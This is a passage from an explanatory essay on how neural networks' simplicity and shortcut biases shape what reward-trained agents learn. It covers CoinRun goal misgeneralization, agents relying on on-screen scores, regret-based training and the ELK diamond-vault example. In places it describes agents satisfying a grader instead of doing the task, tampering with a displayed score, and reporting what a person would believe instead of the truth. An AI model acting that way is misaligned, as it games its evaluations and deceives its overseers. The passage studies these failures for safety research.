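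The theorem gives no figure for how small β must be. If the rest of the prior favoured the harmful model by a million to one, and that model needed only one extra cell, β would have to be below one in a million. But if simpler models use less memory, a tiny β also makes the true model very improbable at the start. The agent learns partly by letting a human mentor choose its actions, and the proven limit on how much it does this has the true model's prior probability in the denominator. A safer β may therefore mean that the agent relies on the mentor for much longer. There is also no proof that the agent is harmless before it settles on a benign model. Cohen and colleagues expect that, well before it could form elaborate plans for the outside world, it will learn that opening the door ends its rewards, but they describe this argument as informal.

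Their evidence for the assumption comes from ten standard test environments for reinforcement learning, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. For each, they found the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. They used the width of the network's widest hidden layer as a stand-in for memory, and the number of quantities that describe the environment's state for the environment's size. Larger environments generally went with wider networks. The pole, with 4 quantities, needed a width of 24, while a two-legged walker with 24 quantities needed 400.

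Cohen and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it is quite indirect. A harder version of the walker has the same 24 quantities but needed a width of 1,600, so difficulty matters as well as size. A network can also balance a pole without having a model that predicts the pole's movements. The assumption is about how much more memory it takes to model a room and its surroundings than the room alone. As Cohen and colleagues say, a better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no existing data for this.

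Even if the assumption is true, a benign model may not be about the measured quantity. Suppose the operator asks for a cancer treatment and rewards proposals that seem likely to work. In one model, reward depends on whether the treatment would work, and in another, on whether the proposal convinces the operator. Both can be benign, because neither requires the agent to change anything outside the room. The memory penalty may well favour the second, because the agent already has to model the operator to predict what they will type. To work out whether a treatment would succeed, it would also have to simulate a patient's body in the same limited memory. Cohen and colleagues accept that their agent has an incentive to be convincing, and that it will be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. They suggest asking the agent in the next episode for the best argument against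 its own proposal.

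## Randomly initialised networks: which functions they favour

Unlike Solomonoff's and Cohen's priors, a neural network's prior is not written down, but researchers can estimate it. A network with random weights already computes some function before any training. Randomly initialising the network many times and counting how often each function appears gives an estimate of its prior over functions.

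### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this with a very small network. It takes seven binary inputs and returns a single 0 or 1. Between the inputs and the output are two layers of 40 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies the activation function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 binary digits, one for each combination, fully describes what the network does. There are 2^128 such strings, about 3 × 10^38, and the network can produce nearly all of them.

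If all these functions were equally likely, ten billion random networks would almost certainly include no two that computed the same one. In fact some functions kept recurring. Their frequencies closely fit the formula

P(function of rank r) = 1 / (88.7 × r)

where the most common function has rank 1. On this formula the most common function turns up about once in 89 draws, and the rarest is some 39 orders of magnitude less likely. Ten billion draws can reveal only about ten of those orders, so the rest is extrapolation. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made very little difference.

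The common functions were simple ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity by running a standard compression method, Lempel-Ziv, on the 128-digit string, which gives a low score to a string with many repeated patterns. They compared the results with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a × K(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the estimated complexity of function f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. When a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit, just as each extra bit of program length halves the weight in Solomonoff's prior. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a complex function must be rare, but a simple one may be rare too. According to a companion argument, most random draws produce functions whose probability is close to the limit. Both arguments describe the form a network's bias takes if it has one, but neither proves that it does.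 The evidence for the bias came from the counts.

The bias arises because many settings of the weights compute the same function. A network returns 0 for every input as long as its final sum never exceeds the threshold, and a vast number of settings meet that condition. An irregular string of outputs requires precisely set weights.

The result doesn't seem to depend on the compression method. Functions whose shortest logical formula was longer were also less probable. In a larger network that labelled 1,000 photographs, sets of labels that were simpler by a different measure of complexity were again more probable.

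### Weakening the preference

These counts don't show whether the simplicity bias is what makes trained networks predict well. Testing this requires changing the bias and seeing whether predictions get worse, which is hard with ReLU networks because their bias barely changes. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, instead used tanh, an S-shaped activation function. Starting a deep tanh network with larger random weights weakens its preference for simple functions.

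They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until every answer was right, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the test half. When the correct function was simple, networks with a typical weight size of 1 did much better than networks with a typical weight size of 8. The networks with smaller weights usually settled on functions simpler than the correct one, and those with larger weights on more complex ones. When the correct function was very complex, both kinds of network did badly.

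The networks with large weights still had a strong simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable in them as the average function. But this bias wasn't strong enough to offset the far greater number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each has probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and the network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. If the probability falls only slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), the total probability at each level grows as 2^(0.1K). Functions of complexity 120 are then about a thousand times as likely, taken together, as functions of complexity 20.

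Mingard and colleagues describe the trained networks with Bayes' rule. Functions that fit all the data keep the relative odds they had in the random network, just as the hypotheses that fit the thousand temperature sensor readings kept their starting odds. Predictions made this way closely matched what gradient descent found in the small networks. The full calculation is too large for handwritten digits and photographs, but larger starting weights and more layers made the predictions worse there too.

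### What gradient descent adds

Random draws would be a complete guide to a trained network only if gradient descent were equally likely to reach any weight setting that fits the training data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested this in small networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. They used a sampling method from statistical physics to estimate how many of the settings that fit the training images reach each level of accuracy on new images. They then compared the typical setting with the ones gradient descent found.

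With 30 handwritten digits to learn from, the typical setting of their basic network classified 28.5% of new digits correctly, compared with 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap also shrank with more data in most of the other comparisons, which helps to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Random fitting did worse than gradient descent in a study that used up to 32 examples, and about as well in one that used far more.

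So gradient descent has a bias of its own, which matters most when data are scarce. This could make it harder to predict what a network will take its reward to be about, since ordinary training may supply no data on that question. Pakman and colleagues didn't study ambiguous training data, but their results give no reason to think that counting random networks would predict what a trained network learns from such data.

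### The architecture as the language

Any prior amounts to a simplicity bias in some language, as Ebtekar and colleagues pointed out. One can apply this to a network by defining the length of a function f in architecture A as

length of f in A = −log₂ P_A(f)

where P_A(f) is the probability that a random network of that design computes f. For a learner with no bias, each of the 2^128 functions is 128 bits long. In the ReLU network, the fitted formula makes the most common function between 6 and 7 bits long. In Mingard's tanh network with large weights, the simplest functions are about 45 bits long. A change in the size of the starting weights can therefore move some lengths by nearly 40 bits. In the example of the errand-running agent, a gap of only 5 bits separated the box from the camera.

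The invariance theorem doesn't apply here, because it compares general-purpose programming languages and a network of fixed size isn't one. Programming languages and networks can differ greatly in which functions are simple. For example, the parity function, which returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, takes one line of code but is hard for ordinary networks to learn. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work that attributes this difficulty to a lack of intermediate steps, meaning simpler patterns that predict part of the answer and that a network could build on.

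In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a network that produce its bias. They gave random weights to networks of many designs and measured the complexity of the resulting functions in three ways, including how rapidly the output varies with the input.

| Design choice | Effect on the complexity of random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activation functions | Lower |
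| Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer | Lower |
| Residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass it | Lower |
| More units in each layer | None |
| More layers | Higher |
| Larger weights | Higher |
| Tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions | Higher |
| Multiplying internal values together, as attention does | Higher |

With ReLU, adding layers or enlarging the weights had almost no effect. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies by making its weights set the strength of each wave in a sum of waves. With random weights, its outputs looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless, much like the learner that gives each of the 19 possible values the same probability.

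A network's design also affects how well it generalises after training. Teney and colleagues trained networks to add several whole numbers, divide the total by 10, and say whether the remainder was small. ReLU networks learned this task. With a divisor of 7 or 4, the right answer alternated more quickly as the total rose, and the ReLU networks learned every training example but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions after being tuned toward more complex functions.

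In a follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined how often the usual bias is the wrong one. They had an algorithm design an activation function for each dataset, starting from a flat line and with no limit on how jagged the function could become. For classifying images, the new functions barely improved on ReLU. When the algorithm started from ReLU instead, it produced something close to GELU, a widely used smooth variant. On 16 tabular datasets, where a small change such as a different day of the week can change the answer abruptly, ordinary networks had generally done worse than decision trees, and the new functions closed the gap. Across 22 arithmetic-like tasks, a single new activation function raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%. The improvements came with more complex learned functions, but complexity alone didn't determine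 accuracy, which differed between networks with equally complex functions on one set of images.

Results for transformers, the design behind most language models, are similar. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) redesigned a transformer's activation functions and part of its attention mechanism for one task at a time. The redesigned networks learned addition two to three times as fast as a standard transformer. But many of the designs did worse than the standard transformer on the other arithmetic and symbol-handling tasks. For English text and computer code, the gains were small but carried over much better from one dataset to another.

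An engineer's choice of architecture therefore helps determine which functions a network favours, as the choice of programming language does for Solomonoff's learner. This choice is less arbitrary than the one between green and grue, because researchers kept ReLU, residual connections and layer normalisation after networks that had them kept predicting well, which resembles Goodman's entrenchment. However, researchers mostly tested these components on labelling images and predicting text, and a component that made networks follow a reward signal instead of the quantity it measures would have passed those tests just as easily.

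### When a longer rule pays for itself

Simplicity competes with accuracy whenever the simplest rule doesn't fit perfectly. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, express the trade-off as a total cost in bits:

cost of a rule = length of the rule + N × extra bits per example

where N is the number of training examples and the extra bits measure how much worse the rule's predictions are than the best possible ones. Suppose one rule is 40 bits longer than another but saves 0.02 bits per example. The shorter rule has the lower total cost up to 2,000 examples, and the longer one has the lower cost after that.

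In experiments on altered images of digits, networks changed the features they relied on in the order this formula predicts. With more data, they first switched from an easy but unreliable cue to the digit's shape. With still more, they could come to rely on complicated markings that happened to identify an image's source.

For reward, the formula's result depends on whether the grader makes mistakes in training. If the signal always agrees with the quantity it measures, a longer rule saves nothing per example, so no amount of data will make it worthwhile. If the grader sometimes makes mistakes, a rule that describes the grader predicts the scores better than a rule about whether the work was good. Enough data will then favour the rule that describes the grader, even if the grader's mistakes take many bits to describe.

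### A mouse, some cheese and the regret landscape

All of these networks learned from labelled examples or text. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the trade-off to reinforcement learning. They measure performance by regret, here a shortfall in the reward that the agent receives rather than in true reward:

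G(w) = R_max − R(w)

where R(w) is the expected reward when the network's weights are w, and R_max is the best achievable.

Their measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Near a trained policy, the volume of weight settings that raise regret by at most a small amount ε is roughly proportional to ε^λ. Halving ε divides this volume by about a billion if λ is 30, and by about 10^38 if λ is 126. A policy with a higher λ therefore needs more precise weights. The random-network experiments rest on a similar idea, but they concern the whole space of weights, while λ describes only the region around one policy.

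Elliott and colleagues prove that an idealised Bayesian learner that has seen n episodes favours regions of the weight space where

n × G + λ × log n

is low. A simple policy with higher regret can therefore beat a complex policy with lower regret at first. The complex one takes over at the value of n where

n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in G)

If the complex policy's λ is higher by 203 and its regret is lower by 0.05, this happens after about 43,000 episodes. If its regret is lower by 0.01, this happens after about 250,000 episodes.

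Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction with a mouse that looks for cheese on a grid of 11 by 11 squares. Reaching the cheese on the first move earns 1, and each further move multiplies the reward by 0.98, so reaching it on the twentieth earns 0.68. In 40% of episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. They trained the network with REINFORCE. The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate the regret exactly.

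Training went through long plateaus separated by sudden changes:

| Stage | What the mouse does | Average estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 30 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 328 |

At each change, the regret dropped sharply and λ rose sharply. The averages come from 25 networks. With other settings, some networks skipped the second stage.

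If training stopped in the second stage, the mouse would mostly go to the corner, although the reward was for reaching the cheese. Here more training corrects this, because the mouse loses reward by going to the corner whenever the cheese is elsewhere. But if the cheese is always in the corner during training, both policies have zero regret, so the difference in G is zero and the complex policy never takes over. Earlier work with this kind of grid found that a mouse trained this way keeps going to the corner even after someone moves the cheese.

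Reducing this kind of regret improves the measured quantity only to the extent that the signal tracks it. If an automated grader passes some broken programs, a policy that exploits this may have lower regret than one that always writes working programs. Longer training would then move the learner away from what the engineers wanted. Elliott and colleagues make the related point that models trained to predict people's preferences may learn that people like longer answers before they learn what makes an answer good.

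The theorem assumes that the best policies almost always get the best possible reward, so it does not apply to many tasks that involve luck. It also describes a Bayesian learner, and how closely gradient descent follows such a learner is an open problem. The gridworld results support the predicted pattern of falling regret and rising complexity, but they come from one small environment.

### Starting from a pretrained model

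Large language models have some of this bias before training. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues gave random weights to GPT-2, an early language model, and had it generate 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens. The sequences were relatively simple and compressible. Changing the activation function affected their complexity in much the same way as it does in small networks.

Reinforcement learning usually starts after the model has been trained on a large part of the internet, so its weights are no longer random. The odds of learning a given function then depend on which functions a few more updates can reach from the pretrained weights, and none of these experiments measured that. Mingard and colleagues suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the training process adds to the simplicity bias of random networks.

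In one experiment in *Neural Redshift*, gradient descent began from weights that computed a complex function, in a network whose design favoured simple ones, and it didn't end up with a complex function. This might suggest that the starting point matters little, but the experiment measured only complexity, not whether a network keeps particular concepts it has already learned, such as what a working program is or what a grader checks for.

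No one can yet compare the lengths of those two concepts in a large model either. Valle Pérez and colleagues could list all 128 inputs and compress the outputs, but a language model might receive far too many different texts to list. If both concepts are short for a model that has read about programs and graders, either one could be slightly shorter than the other.

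## Two cues that always agree: pasted digits and the coin at the end of the level

Researchers can train a network on data in which two cues always agree, instead of comparing the lengths of two concepts. To see which cue the network learned, they then break the link between the cues and check which one its answers follow.

### A digit joined to a photograph

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made images by stacking a handwritten digit and a small photograph. They paired every photograph of a car with a 0 and every photograph of a truck with a 1. They then trained networks of four standard designs to sort 50,000 of these images into the two classes. A network could do this using the digit, the vehicle or both.

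To find out which half a network used, they scrambled one half at a time. For example, they kept the digit in each test image but replaced the photograph with one from another image chosen at random, so the photograph no longer predicted the class. They scored performance on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test images | Score across the four designs |
|---|---|
| Intact | 1.00 |
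| Photograph scrambled | 1.00 |
| Digit scrambled | 0.50 to 0.53 |

The networks had learned the digit and nothing about the vehicle. Scrambling the photographs barely changed even the networks' confidence. Yet one of the designs reached 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the photographs alone, so they weren't too hard to learn. The result was the same with other digits, and with airplanes and ships in place of cars and trucks.

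Shah and colleagues then repeated the test on artificial data, where they could say exactly what made a cue simple. Each example was a list of numbers. For one number, a single threshold separated the two classes. For each of the others, the classes alternated in five or seven bands, so a network needed several thresholds to separate them. Networks relied entirely on the single-threshold number, even when 249 banded numbers predicted the class equally well. Shah and colleagues also proved a similar result for a network with one hidden layer. Morwani, Batra and colleagues later rigorously defined the bias for such networks in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023).

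The networks still relied on the simple cue when it was less accurate. In one dataset, the single-threshold number predicted the class only 95% of the time, while 49 banded numbers always predicted it correctly. The networks scored about 95% on new examples, and fell to chance when the simple number was scrambled. The same networks learned the banded numbers and reached 100% when the simple number was removed, but when it was present they instead memorised most of the training examples it got wrong. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network, and none fixed this.

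Averaging the answers of several networks didn't help, because they all relied on the same cue and made the same mistakes. Training a network on the banded numbers alone before introducing the simple number helped somewhat. The network kept using the banded numbers but came to rely on the simple one as well. A language model that already has a concept of working code may likewise keep it when reward training begins, but this experiment gives no reason to expect the model to ignore an easier cue.

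### How well a cue predicts, and how easily a network finds it

If accuracy alone decided which cue a network learns, the network would have learned the banded numbers. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues therefore separate two properties of a cue in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023). Its predictivity is how often the cue alone gives the right answer. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. For example, many image classifiers rely on texture more than shape, so they might mistake a wrinkly hairless cat for an elephant.

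They built data in which they could adjust the two properties separately. Each example started as two hidden numbers, a "core" cue whose sign gave the right class 90% of the time and a "shortcut" cue that was usually less reliable. They spread both across an input of 100 values. To make the shortcut more available, they scaled up its contribution to the input or made the core cue harder to recover by passing it through more layers of random nonlinear functions.

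Even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut, so they measured the excess:

shortcut bias = network's reliance on the shortcut − ideal classifier's reliance on it

Reliance here means how much more closely a network's answers follow the shortcut than the core cue, and the bias can range from −1 to 1. When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they preferred it even though it was less predictive. One such network had a bias of 0.53.

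Deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear networks had hardly any, but a single hidden layer with ReLU or tanh was enough to produce one. Hermann and colleagues also derived this difference between linear and ReLU networks mathematically, under some simplifying assumptions. The bias also appeared with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. A standard image network relied more on the colour of the larger shape. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied more on the circle's colour even when it was the less reliable guide.

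Predictivity and availability may be harder to separate outside such designed data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability differently and finds that it rises as the shortcut agrees more often with the correct label. If that holds for reward, a signal could become easier to learn because it is almost always right.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) asked the same question about agents that learn from reward. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only touching the coin earns a reward, which is 10. The game generates new levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. But in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next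 to a wall.

Once the agent could reach the coin reliably, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided the enemies and obstacles, so it had kept its skill at the game. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in new surroundings acts competently but pursues a goal other than the one that earned reward in training.

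To make "acts competently toward a goal" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path. One treats it as the work of an agent pursuing some goal R:

P(path | agent) = sum over goals R of P(path | R) × P(R)

The other explanation treats the path as the work of a "device", a fixed rule for choosing moves that need not serve any goal, and sums over such rules in the same way. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low and the agent explanation gives the path a higher probability than the device explanation does. In a test on a small grid, a policy that went to the goal's old position counted as an agent with probability 0.9999, while one that got stuck when its starting point changed scored 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

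When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often in the tests. An agent that always ignored the coin would have lost at most 2% of its reward, but training corrected even that small loss. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and finds that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find them anywhere.

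"Go right" describes what only part of the agent learned. The training method used an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different points in the levels. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimates were highest when the character was beside the wall, but the actor moved the character straight through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. Trained on the same rewards, the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right, but neither had learned to value the coin.

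Agents in other games learned other substitutes. One agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests and trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chest, though it needed only half. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

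The coin is still a standard example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to explain how a model can end up with the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general lemma that if a training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, many ways of training may produce an agent that pursues the different goal in other environments. The lemma shows only that this can happen, and how often it does depends on the learner's inductive bias.

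### When the score is on the screen

The CoinRun agent's input was a picture of the game, and the reward only adjusted its weights, so the agent could see no simple cue that stood for the reward. It learned to move right rather than to pursue the reward signal or the quantity that the signal measured. The results on simplicity and availability would predict this for an agent that can't see its score. Any visible feature that is easy to find and goes along with reward can replace the intended goal.

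Many games do display a score, and many language models see test results or grades as text. This signal takes up a few pixels or tokens, but success at the task depends on the whole scene. The score is like the digit in the pasted-digit experiment, and the task is like the photograph.

Some experiments on games fit that comparison. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes networks that learned to predict from a few frames of a game whether the player had just scored. The researchers blurred one part of the image after another to see which parts the predictions depended on. In Seaquest, the predictions depended most consistently on the score display, which surprised the researchers. They advise removing the display when testing such methods. But in Breakout, which also shows a score, the network relied mostly on the position of the ball.

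*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that played *Sonic the Hedgehog* and earned reward for moving forward through the levels. The agent's choices depended heavily on the panel showing the score and timer. An agent that saw only this panel could still reach the same reward in training. Covering the panel with a black rectangle during training raised performance on new levels by 10%.

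Neither result shows that an agent wanted a high score. The Seaquest network only made predictions, and the Sonic agent may have used the panel as a clock to time its jumps. Agents may also rely less on a display as they train. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learning a version of Pong attended first to the displayed scores, then to the ball, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to their own. Their play improved around when they began attending to their own paddle.

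Hermann and colleagues found that networks favour cues that cover a large area, so the small size of a score display also makes a network less likely to rely on it. The display's simplicity has the opposite effect, and the Seaquest and Breakout results suggest that either effect can be stronger.

Good performance doesn't reveal which cue an agent uses. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes agents that learned to copy an expert player while a strip of pixels at the top of the screen showed the expert's most likely move. Other agents trained with random values in the strip, so they had to learn from the game itself. Both groups played at least as well as people do, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching.

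Cohen expects an agent that takes the displayed score to be its goal to tamper with the display. In his example, a Mario-playing agent convinced that it should maximise the score at the bottom of the screen would probably try to interfere with its own view of that score.

The coin experiment suggests a way to discourage an agent from following a displayed score. Engineers could show a false score in a small share of training levels while still rewarding real success. An agent that followed the display would then lose reward, much as one that ignored the misplaced coins did. Engineers can't do the same with the number the learning algorithm receives, because that number is the reward.

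### Failing to keep both hypotheses open

In the Hear This Idea interview, one of the hosts described a version of the coin experiment with a star in place of the coin. Cohen replied that the agent is "not open minded enough" because it has become sure that its goal is to go right, or sure that its goal is the star, when its experience fits both. He thinks that when the star first appears on the left, the agent should try whichever goal it finds more plausible and update immediately on the reward that follows.

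Cohen added that in some of these experiments the agent can't do this, because it no longer sees any reward. That was true of the CoinRun tests. The researchers had stopped adjusting the network's weights, and the network responded only to what was on the screen, so it learned nothing from running past a coin. Although the training data was ambiguous, the trained network had only one way of acting and no record of the alternative.

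An agent may be able to do better without further reward if it keeps learning from new levels. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), which trained with the coin always on the right and then continued learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, where it received no information about reward. It learned to go for the coin. The changed levels apparently provided evidence, missing from the original ones, that the coin and the end of the level are different things.

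### Asking which concept was meant

Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* proposes that a learner should notice when its data fit several concepts and ask a person which they meant. The essay starts from an old story about a network that seemed to have learned to detect tanks in a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise sunshine. A person looking at the same photographs might have noticed both possibilities and asked which was meant.

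Existing methods for asking questions can miss this kind of ambiguity because many have the learner ask about borderline cases of a concept it has already settled on. A learner that had settled on brightness might generate meaningless patterns of medium brightness and ask whether they show tanks. The person would answer no every time. The learner would conclude that tanks need very bright light and would never discover that it had the wrong concept.

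Arbital suggests several ways to look for a second concept. One is to block the concept the learner has found and see whether it can learn a substantially different one from the same data. Another is to generate new examples of the learned concept and check whether a second network can tell them from the real ones. If the generated pictures showed sunny fields without tanks, the second network could tell them apart, because the real pictures also contain tanks.

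A commenter objects that a moderately sophisticated system could already work out what the person would say about each case, so the hard part would be getting it to care about the answer rather than to notice the ambiguity. A reply points out that a system can't rely on knowing what a "user" is, or what a user wants, while it is still learning these things. A further comment accepts this but adds that the system could use its easier, earlier conclusions to guide the harder ones. The objection seems stronger for today's language models, which know a good deal about what people want, than for a network that starts from random weights.

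### Two heads that must disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, turn a similar idea into a working method. Suppose every training photograph of a cow has a grassy background and every one of a camel has sand. A classifier could learn the animal or the background. Lee and colleagues give one network two output layers, called heads, and train both to label the photographs correctly. They also supply unlabelled photographs in which animals and backgrounds occur in other combinations, and train the heads to give unrelated answers to those:

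total loss = labelling errors of both heads + λ × mutual information between their answers on unlabelled images

Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's, and λ sets how much this counts. If the answers are nearly independent, the heads have probably learned different cues. Rewarding opposite answers wouldn't work, because a head could use the background, as the other head does, and reverse its answer. The mutual information would then be high, because each answer would completely reveal the other. A further, optional term stops a head from giving every unlabelled image the same answer.

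A person then labels a few of the images the heads disagree on most, and the method keeps the head that gets more of them right. One labeled image, such as a photograph of a cow in a desert, might be enough to choose between them.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on the digits joined to photographs, counting the vehicle as the correct cue. When the two cues always agreed in training, other methods did no better than guessing, while theirs reached over 75%. A single label was enough to pick the right head. They also tested it on bird photographs, where every training image showed a water bird over water or a land bird over land. The table gives each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

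| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two networks trained independently | 34.8% |
| Two independent networks, then a choice between them | 36.0% |
| Two heads trained to disagree, then a choice between them | 82.4% |

Choosing between two independent networks hardly helped, because both had usually learned the background. With four labels, the method also did better than two methods that adjusted a network using 128. But on a standard set of celebrity photographs, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, while a rival method reached 81.1% when its developers could tune it using group labels.

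For reward, one head might learn to predict the number on the magic box and the other the number visible to the camera. The method could produce that split only if some of the unlabelled images showed a card blocking the camera's view of the box. Without such images, the heads could still disagree, but nothing would steer them toward this particular difference. Most of the images with a blocked view wouldn't need a reward label, but someone would have to know what the box really showed in at least one of them.

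### Training where regret is highest

If distinguishing cases exist but are rare, a training algorithm could instead search for them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study this with a mouse that should find cheese in a maze, where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. A level is distinguishing if the mouse can lose substantial reward by heading for the corner.

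Ordinary training maximises average reward over the training levels, and in practice it stops a little short of the best possible average. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels and ε the shortfall at which training may stop. If the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, a mouse that plays perfectly in ordinary levels but heads for the corner in distinguishing ones falls at most α short of the best average. So if α is no larger than ε, training may stop with a mouse that pursues the corner. For example, if the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of levels, always going to the corner lowers the average reward by at most 0.01.

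Their alternative is to minimise the worst regret, where G(π, θ) is how far policy π falls short of the best achievable reward in level θ:

chosen policy = argmin over π of [ max over θ of G(π, θ) ]

A policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. If training gets within ε of that, the mouse's regret is at most ε in every level, however rare that level was in training. Both results describe what training permits, not which goal a network's inductive bias would favour.

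In practice, an algorithm acts as an adversary. It collects levels where the agent's regret seems high and trains the agent on them. A more advanced version also creates new levels by making small changes to these. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary training in three kinds of maze, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

In two of the mazes, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough, so the 2% that corrected the CoinRun agent isn't a general threshold. In the maze with the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods produced the right goal at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. The most advanced of these methods, which used the exact best reward for each level, performed well in all three mazes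 at every share above zero.

That exact figure is rarely available. When the same method had to estimate the best reward from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the maze with keys and chests, because an agent rarely gets a high reward there by chance. The methods also rely on amplifying distinguishing levels, so when training began with none, they failed unless changes to existing levels could create some.

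Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels. This is reasonable for cheese in a maze, where the program that runs the maze can check whether the mouse has reached it. The assumption fails when the reward signal differs from the quantity it is supposed to measure. If an automated grader wrongly fails some working programs, a model that always writes working programs has high measured regret on those tasks. The adversary would select those tasks, and training on them would teach the model to satisfy the grader.

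## The diamond in the vault: reporting what is true or what a person would believe

A person who labels training examples can be wrong, just as an automated grader can, so a network that learns from the labels might come to give either the true answer or the answer the person would give. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) looked for a training method that would favour the true answer. They wrote their report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, for the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety.

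The example is a computer-controlled vault that protects a diamond. A model called the predictor takes video from a camera in the vault and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. But a video can look good because the diamond is safe, or because someone has swapped it for a fake or tampered with the camera. The predictor has to take a swap into account to predict the video correctly, so it must contain information about the swap somewhere.

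Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on cases simple enough that they are confident of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly when they can't tell.

### Two reporters with the same score

To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net. This is a network of variables, such as whether a robber enters and what the camera shows, in which each variable depends on certain others. The predictor's variables may be very different from the people's.

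One possible reporter is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's variables into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the direct translator searches those points for the diamond and gives its location. The other is the human simulator, which takes only the planned actions and the predicted video and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

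The direct translator corresponds to the distal model of the magic box, and the human simulator to a proximal one. They give the same answers in training because people labelled only cases they understood. If the diamond were stolen in a way that nobody could detect on video, the direct translator would answer that it is gone, while the human simulator would answer that it is safe.

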